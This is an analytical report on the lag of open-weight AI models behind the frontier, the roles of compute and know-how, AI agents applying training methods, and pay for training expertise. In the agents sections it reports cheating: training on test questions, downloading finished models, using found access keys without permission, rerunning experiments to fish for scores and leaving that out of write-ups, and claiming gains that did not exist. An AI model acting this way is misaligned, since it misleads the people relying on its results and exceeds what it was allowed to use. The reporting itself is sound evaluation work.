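K2 Horizon scored 47, so its lag in months depends on when a closed model first reached that score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) lists GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, at 51 on version 4.1. K2 Horizon was therefore at least six months behind, and more if an earlier closed model had also reached 47.

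The lag looks longer on the Epoch index. In a comparison by IFM, K2 Horizon beat Inkling, an open-weight model from Thinking Machines Lab, on 13 of 18 tests. Inkling scores 148.7 on the Epoch index. The frontier passed that level with GPT-5 in August 2025, 13 months before K2 Horizon launched. K2 Horizon may be somewhat better than Inkling, so its lag could be shorter than 13 months.

Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index can't be compared. By late October, K2 Horizon's score had dropped to 31, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. Claude Fable 5.1's score later dropped to 50, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*. Neither model had become worse. Comparing K2 Horizon's old score of 47 with Fable's new 50 would give a gap of 3 points, and comparing K2 Horizon's new score with Fable's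 old one would give a gap of 35.

The scores fell because the tests changed. The day after K2 Horizon's launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 4.2 of its index. It dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that had become too easy, and added long office projects and questions about professional documents. It also doubled the weight of private test material to 40 percent to make it harder for developers to tune their models to the index. VentureBeat reported that an earlier change, to version 4.0, had cut the top scores from 73 to 50 or below. Because of these changes, Raschka (2026), who catalogs model designs, keeps scores from different versions in separate fields.

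Even a small update to an index can noticeably change a model's score. Artificial Analysis (2026) said version 4.1.1 of its index moved most models by less than a point, but GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, went from 51 in June to 53 in August. Epoch's scores also shift because it refits the whole index when it adds models and tests. GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 in May to 161.7 in August.

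### Why the lag depends on the test

GPQA Diamond alone understates how far K2 Horizon trails GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed model below the frontier. K2 Horizon scored 87.3 percent on GPQA Diamond, close to Terra's 89.6, but on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, it scored 8.6 percent to Terra's 22.9.

In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why the gap between developers closes on some measures but not others. They compare a developer whose spending on training grows exponentially with one on a fixed budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. If a measure has a maximum, such as 100 percent, the gap between their scores eventually shrinks to zero because both approach that maximum. If it has no maximum, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log C), an extremely slow-growing function of training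 compute, C.

The same skill can often be measured by accuracy or by error rate. A model that gets 98 percent of questions right is only two points ahead of one that gets 96 percent, but it makes half as many mistakes. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. The two points matter little to someone who checks every answer, but a lot to someone who wants the model to complete a hundred steps unsupervised.

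### Estimates for open-weight models

The estimates in this part are only for open-weight models. Fully open models are further behind.

In autumn 2026, Hugging Face put the lag at two to five months. yaroslavvb found a lag of 3.4 months in June. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May, up from three in its previous estimate.

Epoch's estimate of the lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch resamples the benchmark scores many times, refits the index each time, and counts an open-weight model as caught up with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. If Epoch required a higher score outright, the lag would be six months. The average gap of 8 points also comes to about seven months at 14 points a year.

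Epoch adds that the real lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's later *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for particular skills: six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in reasoning about furniture assembly.

*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports the longest lag. It compares the dates when open and closed models first passed various scores on 17 benchmarks. The lag was four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. The private benchmarks are a better guide to general ability because developers can't train for their questions, though eight is a small sample.

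The post also concludes that the lag has grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. But yaroslavvb's figures show it shrinking, from 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 2.2 months for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026. V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart, so the apparent trend depends heavily on the starting point. yaroslavvb also measures the lag on the day a new open-weight model sets a record, when the lag is shortest, while Epoch averages over every day.

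### Reasoning learned from other models

Distillation makes it harder to tell how good the fully open recipes are, because a model trained on a stronger model's answers also picks up ability that came from the stronger model's private data and methods.

In DeepSeek's work on R1, reinforcement learning alone brought Qwen2.5-32B to 47 percent on the mathematics test AIME 2024. Training the same model on examples written with R1 instead brought it to 72.6 percent. A developer using a fully open recipe could therefore report a much higher reasoning score with a strong teacher model than without one.

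Several fully open models were trained, directly or indirectly, on the outputs of other developers' models. Olmo 3 was trained on Qwen's answers, and Nemotron 3 Ultra had a teacher trained on solutions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Baseten's *K2-Horizon-0.9B* describes the smallest K2 Horizon model as distilled from several teachers but doesn't name them. If they were IFM's own larger models, this last step used no outside models.

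The K2 Horizon flagship was trained partly on text generated by Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B scores about 141 on the Epoch index, well below the rough estimate of 149 for K2 Horizon. So the flagship probably also gained a good deal from the rest of its training.

Outsiders can download strong open-weight models to use as teachers, so a distilled model is fair evidence of what they can build now. It is weaker evidence that public documents explain how to train a model to reason as well without a teacher. If companies stopped releasing strong open-weight models, fully open developers would have to keep using older teachers or find another way to improve.

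When Nathan Lambert left Ai2 in 2026, he wrote on Interconnects that fully open post-training recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further behind. He cited how quickly other developers were improving their models through distillation and training on agent tasks. He also said Olmo was far behind the best models of its size. Lambert knows this work unusually well, but he gave no measurements. K2 Horizon is a partial counterexample, since it beat GPT-5.6 Terra by 34.0 to 28.7 on a test of customer service for a bank.

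### Compute or know-how

A year's lag could mean that fully open developers lack secret techniques, or simply that they have fewer chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these explanations with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated each model's compute with the usual formula and used its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They then fitted this equation:

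ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score as a fraction, corrected for guessing. The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term, or "secret sauce", captures how much better a company's models are than their compute and release date would predict. The remainder is what is specific to one model.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32 percent of the differences in scores, and 47 percent was particular to individual models. Developer-specific technique explained 14 to 34 percent, depending on which developers and model sizes the sample included, and shared progress explained 3 to 10 percent.

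Compute mattered much more at the frontier, where it accounted for 80 to 90 percent of performance. The best model in the first part of the sample was Llama 2 70B, with about 10^23.9 FLOP, and the best in the last part was GPT-4.5, with an estimated 10^27.6. That difference of 3.7 powers of ten adds 0.79 × 3.7, or about 2.9, to the left side of the equation. The actual rise was 2.5, because shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3, but GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's standards subtracted 1.3.

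If this still holds, fully open models trail the frontier mainly because their developers have less compute. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5 is ten times that.

Compute may matter less than it appears to. The company effects are least certain for frontier companies. The estimate for OpenAI is 0.81, with a standard error of 0.69. Taken at face value, this means OpenAI needs about a tenth as much compute as a small developer to get the same score, but the data are also consistent with no advantage. Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates of compute for some of the largest closed models, although leaving those models out did not change the overall pattern.

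They also count the use of teacher models as part of a company's technique, so some of the "secret sauce" is distillation. Their example of an efficient small model is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4 FLOP. Nvidia made it by cutting down a 15B model and distilling the original into the smaller one, using 94 billion tokens. That distillation took 6 × (4 × 10⁹) × (94 × 10⁹), or about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which nearly matches their figure, so they seem to have left out the much larger amount of compute used to train the 15B model.

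The most serious limitation is that Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models because they had no data on the compute those models use while answering. Including them left the overall shares unchanged but made frontier progress appear less dependent on training compute. Technique also seems to have mattered most in reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 on the Epoch index, and the additional training that turned it into R1 raised the score to 140. A month later, GPT-4.5, which was not a reasoning model, scored 138 with an estimated thousand times V3's training compute.

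OpenAI had this technique first and kept its methods private when it released o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek published its own method four months later. So a technique can improve a model as much as a very large increase in compute would and still not stay exclusive for long.

The scores of more recent models also differ in ways that compute does not explain. By Epoch AI's rough estimates, Grok 4 took more than seven times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored about three points higher. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half as much as Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining. Yet its July 2026 update scored 154, 11 points above Nvidia's model from the month before. The frontier advances by 14 points a year, so that gap is equivalent to more than nine months of progress. DeepSeek may have had better data, used more compute in post-training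 or known something that Nvidia did not, but the published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

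## AI agents as users of published training methods

An outsider who lacks the know-how to use a published training method can now ask an AI agent for help. An agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs, read the results and try again. The models behind today's agents were trained on a large share of the public papers and code about training models. If agents can also apply this material, people who could not have followed a published method themselves may be able to use one, and the number of skilled engineers becomes a poorer guide to how many groups can train a model.

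Turning a paper into working code takes a lot of work. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues asked agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch and divided the job into 8,316 separately graded items, more than 400 per paper.

### Post-training a small model

*PostTrainBench* (2026) describes a test in which an agent handles a whole stage of training. The agent gets a small base model, one H100 and ten hours, which is about $20 of computing at $2 an hour. It must find its own data and choose its own method to raise the model's score on a particular benchmark. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2 percent. The developers' official post-trained versions of the same models averaged 51.1 percent.

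*TrainExplorer* (2026) gives newer scores for one of the base models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

| Who did the post-training | Tool use (BFCL) | School math (GSM8K) | Chat (ArenaHard) | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 0.0 | 21.1 | 0.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 93.5 | 75.0 | 13.6 | 36.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 47.0 | 51.5 | 37.2 | 30.8 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, open-weight) | 0.0 | 76.4 | 28.5 | 30.3 |
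| Alibaba | 84.0 | 82.2 | 49.2 | 44.8 |

Sol covered about four fifths of the distance between the base model and Alibaba's version. The agents had the advantage of tuning a model for a single test, while Alibaba's model has to be good at everything. But Alibaba presumably used far more compute than the agents' ten hours on one chip. Sol beat Alibaba's model at tool use, where a model mostly has to learn a strict format, and did badly at open-ended chat.

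Some agents in the March test cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had come across to generate data without permission. Newcomers who need an agent because they lack the skill are the least able to check its work, whereas an experienced engineer would be suspicious of a score that rose too easily.

### Inventing a method and copying one

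*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI, in which agents had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published method in which a model acts as its own teacher and learns from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours, or about $6,000 at $2 an hour. Neither had seen the SDPO paper, and Epoch cut off their internet access.

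Epoch measured how much of SDPO's improvement each agent achieved:

share = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's improvement over the baseline. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, that would mean a score of 51.5. A generous assessment would give Sol 35 percent, but its method made training much slower, and the 15 percent figure compares scores after similar amounts of time. The gain seems to have come from older methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5 claimed a gain, but its method did not improve performance.

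Both agents also repeated nearly identical runs until one scored higher by chance. If chance variation in scores has a standard deviation of one point, the best of five identical runs will be about 1.2 points too high on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol's write-up left its reruns out.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch had finished. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and both showed signs of having memorized its details. Astra got the highest score of all by rebuilding part of SDPO. It did not disclose this, but it had searched the starting code for the method's name. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but stopped after several experiments went badly. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper and ran it again. None of these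 attempts matched the result in the original paper.

This is close to a test of how useful a paper is to a reader who can't question its authors. The agents had the text, plenty of computing power and strong programming skills, but they fell short, as did the scientists who tried to build a TEA laser from articles. Owen and Bye conclude that implementing an idea remains a bottleneck even for a model that already knows it. When a partly implemented method gives a bad result, someone has to judge whether the method or the code is at fault, and Fable 5.1 may have blamed the method too soon.

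The evidence is thin, though. Epoch tested only one method, and it had asked the agents for a new technique, so an agent that recognized SDPO had some reason to try something else. Astra's better score may be due as much to a stronger model as to knowledge of the paper. Human experts also struggle with this kind of work, as the DAPO team did when it first tried to match DeepSeek's result. Without comparing the agents to a human newcomer working from the same paper on the same budget, it is hard to tell whether they did badly or the paper left too much out.

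### Good engineering, poor judgement

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own model use, and further credits for chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

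The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem they met. When four rented machines kept crashing, an agent traced the fault to a missing system directory. The researchers had to patch one bug in the agent software. Most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The agents were poor at deciding what was worth pursuing. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak tests, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When their own reviewing program rejected every draft, they added caveats instead of rethinking the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. The Glasgow physicists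 who measured sapphire had also been tempted to stop too early.

The sample is only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The rejections are also weaker evidence about whether AI agents can reproduce published training than about whether they can do original research, because rerunning Olmo 3 takes a great deal of engineering but no original ideas.

Judgement matters again when a run goes wrong. Kirgis and colleagues mention other tests in which agents beat human experts, including one on speeding up the training of a GPT-2-sized model. In such tests the agent can try a change, get a reliable score and try again. An engineer whose 32B model develops loss spikes can't do this, because each attempt may take days and still give an ambiguous result. Marin's team tried several plausible fixes before one worked.

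### Agents inside OpenAI

Some of the best evidence that agents can replace help from colleagues comes from OpenAI, where several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments were failing. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that attendance fell during the year and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers also asked fewer questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel to which those questions moved.

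Scientists who wanted a working TEA laser had to get this kind of help through visits and phone calls. But OpenAI's agents are probably better informed than an outsider's would be, because they work with the company's own code and experiments. The people asking them for help also worked at a frontier research organization and could tell a useful answer from a bad one. A person stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

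OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report followed on 18 November. It estimates how often agents finish delegated work without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| How long the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

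OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may not explain the whole rise.

From August to mid-October, agents' success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Monitoring was once a standard example of a skill learned through practice. Meta's engineers watched OPT-175B train through the night and learned from experience which signs meant trouble. An agent that handles four in five monitoring tasks could take over most of a small team's night shifts. However, an agent with a high average success rate could still miss the problems that matter most, such as Hugging Face's parallelism bug, which left the loss curve looking normal.

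The low figure for serving code is a handicap in training too, because reinforcement learning needs software that generates answers quickly.

OpenAI's researchers had mixed opinions of the agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key pretraining insights for the next version. One had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas.

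Real work also seems harder for agents than the usual tests suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time. The length extrapolated from the benchmarks of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, is 33 times the length inside OpenAI.

### Who gets the help

Agents could make training skill available to anyone who can pay for them. In the main experiments by Kirgis and colleagues, model use cost less than $1,300 for each of the two agents, far less than an engineer's salary. Researchers are also training models specifically for this work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a supply of practice tasks from which a model can learn to do post-training. If someone released the weights of such a model, other people could use it to apply training skills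 that nobody had managed to write down.

A hobby project gives some idea of where newcomers start, although its write-up doesn't mention any help from agents. *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes how a few people took turns pretraining a small mixture-of-experts model on rented chips. They used DeepSeek-V3's published method for balancing the experts. They wanted the finished model to use one routed expert per token, but they found that they had to train it with two. Their router weights each chosen expert's output by its share of the chosen experts' scores. For scores g₁ and g₂, the first expert's weight is

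g₁ / (g₁ + g₂)

With only one expert, this becomes g₁/g₁, which is always 1 whatever the score, so the router gets almost no signal to learn from. V3 picks eight experts per token, so someone copying its method would have no reason to expect this problem. An agent might spot it, and an experiment using little compute would confirm it. But the whole run took only about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a 300,000th of V3's pretraining, and small runs don't have many of the problems that made larger ones difficult.

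The companies that build the best agents may benefit most. The Rundown AI points out that they can use new models internally before outsiders get them, and can afford to use them heavily. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. One in ten used at least $23,000 a day. In a survey, the median researcher said they would give up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep frontier agents for three months. At Anthropic, METR found that models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR had no controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative.

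AI agents already do much of the engineering that a newcomer needs to follow a known recipe, so more groups should be able to train models like those that Ai2 and Marin have documented. But agents probably also help experienced researchers at the frontier who have private code, more chips and the judgement to catch bad results. More groups could therefore learn to train large models without getting any closer to matching the best ones.

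Restricting access to the best agents would slow outsiders down, but probably not for long. Open-weight models trail closed ones by months, and Kimi K3 was only half a point behind Claude Opus 4.8 at post-training Qwen3-4B. A company that sells access to its agents can refuse customers or keep records of their use, but nobody can do either to a group running Kimi K3 on its own chips. An inspector watching for experienced engineers to change jobs might also see nothing unusual.

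## What pay and poaching say about the scarcity of training expertise

Companies have so far been paying more than ever for human skill in training AI, though AI agents may eventually make that skill less valuable. In 2025 Meta offered several AI researchers packages worth $100 million or more. Such offers suggest that very few people can train a frontier model, but companies may have other reasons to pay so much, even if hundreds of engineers could do the work adequately. If very few people can do it, a treaty inspector could concentrate on them.

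### Meta's offers and what happened next

Meta began recruiting for a new superintelligence lab in June 2025. It bought 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the effort, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). The stake cost $14.3 billion, and *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* reports that Meta also agreed to buy a venture capital firm before hiring its two founders. Google had earlier spent about $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind today's language models, according to the Chinese outlet 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). Deals like these can include shares, technology and other staff, so their prices are a poor guide to what one researcher's skill is worth.

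Offers to individuals are a better guide to how scarce training expertise is. Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass* that Meta contacted more than 100 OpenAI employees and hired at least 10. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also tried to buy Thinking Machines Lab. When its founder, Mira Murati, refused, he approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees.

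| Researcher and previous employer | Reported offer | How well attested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch, Thinking Machines | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | Unnamed sources; Meta called the description "inaccurate and ridiculous" | Refused, then joined a few months later |
| Matt Deitke, a startup | $250 million over four years | Press report; Meta would not comment | Joined |
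| Ruoming Pang, Apple | About $200 million over several years | Press report; Apple would not comment | Joined |
| Lucas Beyer and two colleagues, OpenAI | $100 million signing bonus | Beyer called it "fake news" | Joined |

The smaller figures are more believable. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, reportedly told employees that some new hires had received offers of $100 million in total pay, though not as signing bonuses. Zuckerberg said many of the published numbers were wrong but the best people commanded "an absolute premium", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* (2025). The $1.5 billion figure depended on top bonuses and an extraordinary rise in Meta's share price. BGR's *Thinking Machines Lab AI Engineers Refused Meta's $1 Billion Hiring Offers* notes that Meta admitted only to contacting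 "a handful" of people at the lab.

Some researchers, such as Deitke, bargained for more. His first offer was about $125 million, according to The Star's *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025), and it doubled before he joined. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that Meta had pursued half of his direct reports and that all of them had refused, according to Roytburg's *Inside Silicon Valley’s ‘soup wars’* (2025). Chen had an obvious interest in saying so, and OpenAI was worried enough to raise its own pay. The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent* reports that he told staff the company was "recalibrating comp". OpenAI later offered retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and let new employees collect their shares sooner, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Apple, by contrast, made no counter-offer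 to Pang.

Several of Meta's expensive recruits did not stay long. Jiahui Yu, a former OpenAI researcher, announced in August 2026 that he was leaving after 14 months to start a company, and Pang had already left by then, according to *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 智东西. Tulloch was leaving in September. According to a source cited in Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026), he had waited until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant.

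Google, like Meta, was losing people. In one week of June 2026, Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had led Google's work on predicting protein shapes, left for Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*).

### Why high pay need not mean few capable people

Suppose a company plans to spend $10 billion on computing, and several hundred engineers could each run the training adequately. One of them would make it 2 percent more efficient than the next-best candidate would. The most the company should pay to get that engineer instead is

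extra value = computing budget × advantage over the next-best candidate

which comes to $10 billion × 0.02, or $200 million. The company could rationally pay this even though it has hundreds of other people to choose from.

If the same engineer worked on K2 Horizon's flagship model, which took roughly $3 million of computing to pretrain, the 2 percent advantage would be worth $60,000. The engineer's skill and scarcity would be the same, but the budget is more than 3,000 times smaller.

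The engineer also needs a second rich bidder to collect the full $200 million. If the only other bidder has a $3 billion budget, the engineer is worth $60 million to that company, and the richer one can win by offering slightly more. This helps explain why offers jumped in the summer of 2025, after a very rich company started bidding, even though the number of skilled people could hardly have fallen in a few months.

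Tulloch's pay provides a rough check on this argument. In 2016 OpenAI tried to hire him from Facebook, as Meta was then called, and an OpenAI executive wrote in an email that Tulloch was earning $800,000 a year. The disputed 2025 offer works out to up to $250 million a year, about 300 times as much, which is equivalent to multiplying his pay by about 1.9 each year for nine years.

Computing budgets seem to have grown faster. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite estimates that the computing used for the largest models doubled about every six months, while the computing available per dollar doubled about every two years. Subtracting half a doubling a year from two leaves 1.5, so spending on the largest runs would have grown by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, each year. If those trends continued until 2025, even the most extreme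 offer rose more slowly than the budgets. Tulloch had also gained nine years of experience, so we need not assume that people like him had become rarer.

The economist Avi Goldfarb makes a similar argument about profits. Meta earned $62.4 billion in 2024, and someone who raised that by 10 percent would be underpaid at $100 million. Goldfarb adds that nobody knows how much difference AI will make, so it isn't clear whether star researchers are overpaid or underpaid. The $200 million example has the same weakness, because a company can't measure an engineer's 2 percent advantage before hiring them. It has to go by reputation, which also has value apart from the engineer's skill. Amy Anton, a recruiter, told the Inquirer that a famous researcher attracts others.

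### Paying for a rival's secrets

Meta may also have been paying for knowledge of its rivals' methods. Seven of the 11 recruits that Wang first announced had worked at OpenAI. One of them, Trapit Bansal, had helped create o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Meta had no public reasoning model at the time.

By then, DeepSeek's report on R1 had been public for about half a year. If Meta still wanted people who had built such models, it presumably thought they knew something useful that the report didn't contain. That could have been a newer secret, or the judgement to make a published method work.

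Deitke's offer is harder to explain this way. He was 24, had dropped out of graduate school and had worked at Ai2, which publishes its methods. He could hardly have brought Meta many of OpenAI's secrets, so Meta was probably paying mostly for the work it expected him to do.

A company may hire people partly to keep them away from competitors. Zuckerberg's approach to Thinking Machines' staff after Murati refused to sell is consistent with that motive, but equally consistent with simply wanting the staff.

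The law does little to stop methods from spreading when people change jobs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all based in California, which voids nearly all contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a company sue someone who takes its secrets, but a court can't use it to keep engineers out of a new job merely because of what they know. Lawsuits therefore tend to be about copied files. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential material before accepting a job at OpenAI. The next month xAI sued OpenAI, which denied wrongdoing.

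A departing engineer isn't allowed to take the training code but can use the general skill learned by writing it. Knowledge of failures is especially hard to control. If an engineer remembers that a certain data mixture did badly at full size, the new employer can skip an experiment like the $67,000 one Nvidia ran, and the old employer will probably never find out.

Luke Metz's career shows how quickly training expertise could move between companies. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* that he left OpenAI for Thinking Machines in 2024, returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and joined Meta that August. Nobody has shown what knowledge he took with him, if any. Baviskar and colleagues offer more systematic evidence about a different kind of move, following the former students of about 2,000 leading AI scientists from universities into companies. They cite earlier research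 in which inventors who changed jobs carried knowledge between firms, and argue that a new hire also brings contacts who can answer questions later.

### What ordinary engineers earn

If people who can train large models were extremely scarce, their pay should all have soared like Deitke's. Fortune (2025) put the median pay of a Meta research scientist at around $400,000 a year, ranging from $305,000 for mid-level jobs to $581,000 for senior ones. Deitke's $62.5 million a year is about 150 times the median. Stock and bonuses can double or triple ordinary pay, but he would still earn at least 50 times as much.

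Ordinary researchers were already expensive before large language models existed. In 2014 the AI company DeepMind spent about $345,000 per employee. That figure isn't strictly comparable with Meta's salaries, but it suggests that ordinary pay has grown by a small multiple and pay at the very top by a very large one. We would expect this if competent people were fairly scarce and companies with enormous budgets were also competing for a few stars.

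Some companies have been laying people off, including Amazon, which confirmed in July 2026 that it was cutting jobs in the division that builds its large models (Millward, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*, 2026). The cuts fell mainly on people who customized and post-trained models, according to employees quoted in 茄子's *亚马逊AGI团队被曝裁员* (2026). A few days later, PYMNTS's *Amazon Mounts AI Reorganization Following Layoffs* (2026) noted that Amazon was reportedly also phasing out several of its own models. Laid-off American staff received 90 days' pay and benefits, plus severance.

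A company that still wanted to build better models was therefore willing to lose people with post-training experience. Amazon did not disclose how many people it dismissed, and some of them may have done fairly routine work for customers or found new jobs within days. The head of the division had also admitted in June that Amazon's models were not at the frontier on the most demanding tasks. The layoffs suggest that experience training a large model doesn't guarantee a job, but they are weak evidence about how many people have the rarest skills.

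### What a team knows

Teams train frontier models, so hiring individual researchers may not be enough. In Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, Nathan Lambert, formerly of Ai2, describes how the work is organized, drawing partly on private conversations with leaders at frontier labs. A few people have to make the final decisions about a model's architecture and data, and he thinks adding staff cannot speed this up. A company can easily enlarge the teams that collect data or write tests. But if those teams hide results from each other, or fight to get their own work into the final model, the company can do a lot of good research and still fail to combine it.

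A successful team therefore knows things that no single member could write down, such as whose results to trust, which scores to ignore and who must hear about a problem before the next run. Lambert suggested that Meta had talent and resources but still seemed to be looking for a culture that could put them to use. He also advised teams to expect failed runs and not to overreact to them.

Meta's superintelligence lab has since provided a partial test of this. It released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after Zuckerberg announced the lab. People hired from several rivals could evidently learn to work together in less than a year. But Meta already had plenty of chips and had trained the Llama models, so a new organization might need longer.

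People who change employers together can also bring their team's knowledge with them. More than 20 OpenAI colleagues followed Murati to Thinking Machines, many from the post-training group that had built ChatGPT. Microsoft hired more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google in 2025, and at least ten from Ai2 the next year. An inspector would probably notice a group move more easily than a single engineer changing jobs.

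### Which skill a treaty would need to watch

Companies pay the highest salaries to people they hope will improve on the best existing models. Roytburg cites unnamed industry insiders who think fewer than 1,000 researchers worldwide could push the frontier "on their own". She doesn't explain how they reached that number, and it excludes people who could do so only as part of a team.

Elite researchers' influence over their employers, as well as their pay, is a sign that they are hard to replace. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) includes a report that a small group of these researchers had been challenging executives at OpenAI and other companies. It suggests that any deal the companies made with the US government or each other would need the group's approval.

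But a company's lead should last a long time if it depends on irreplaceable people. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that leads disappear within months, citing a drop in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from nine to two percent in 13 months. This drop somewhat overstates how quickly leads disappear, since gaps in test scores shrink anyway as both sides approach the maximum.

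Lambert estimates that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. His example is Tülu 3, an Ai2 post-training project. Its more than 20 authors worked on it from July to November 2024 and tested about 1,000 checkpoints. He thought two to four focused engineers could apply the same methods afterwards. They would still need computing power, which he calls the biggest bottleneck, and his estimate doesn't cover pretraining.

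Pilz and colleagues offer a useful way to think about the difference. They write the performance a developer can reach as

performance = f(investment)

and assume that f improves over time as chips and algorithms get better. The improvement has two effects. A given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it, which they call the access effect. The same investment also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect, so the richest developers can stay ahead. For example, training a program to recognize 93 percent of images in a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

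Published training methods probably affect skill similarly. Ai2's records make it easier for a newcomer to train a model like Olmo 3, but the best engineers at OpenAI can also read them and work on harder problems. The number of people able to train a model as good as last year's best can therefore grow quickly without making top engineers less valuable to their employers. An inspector who looked only at those engineers' pay would miss this growth.

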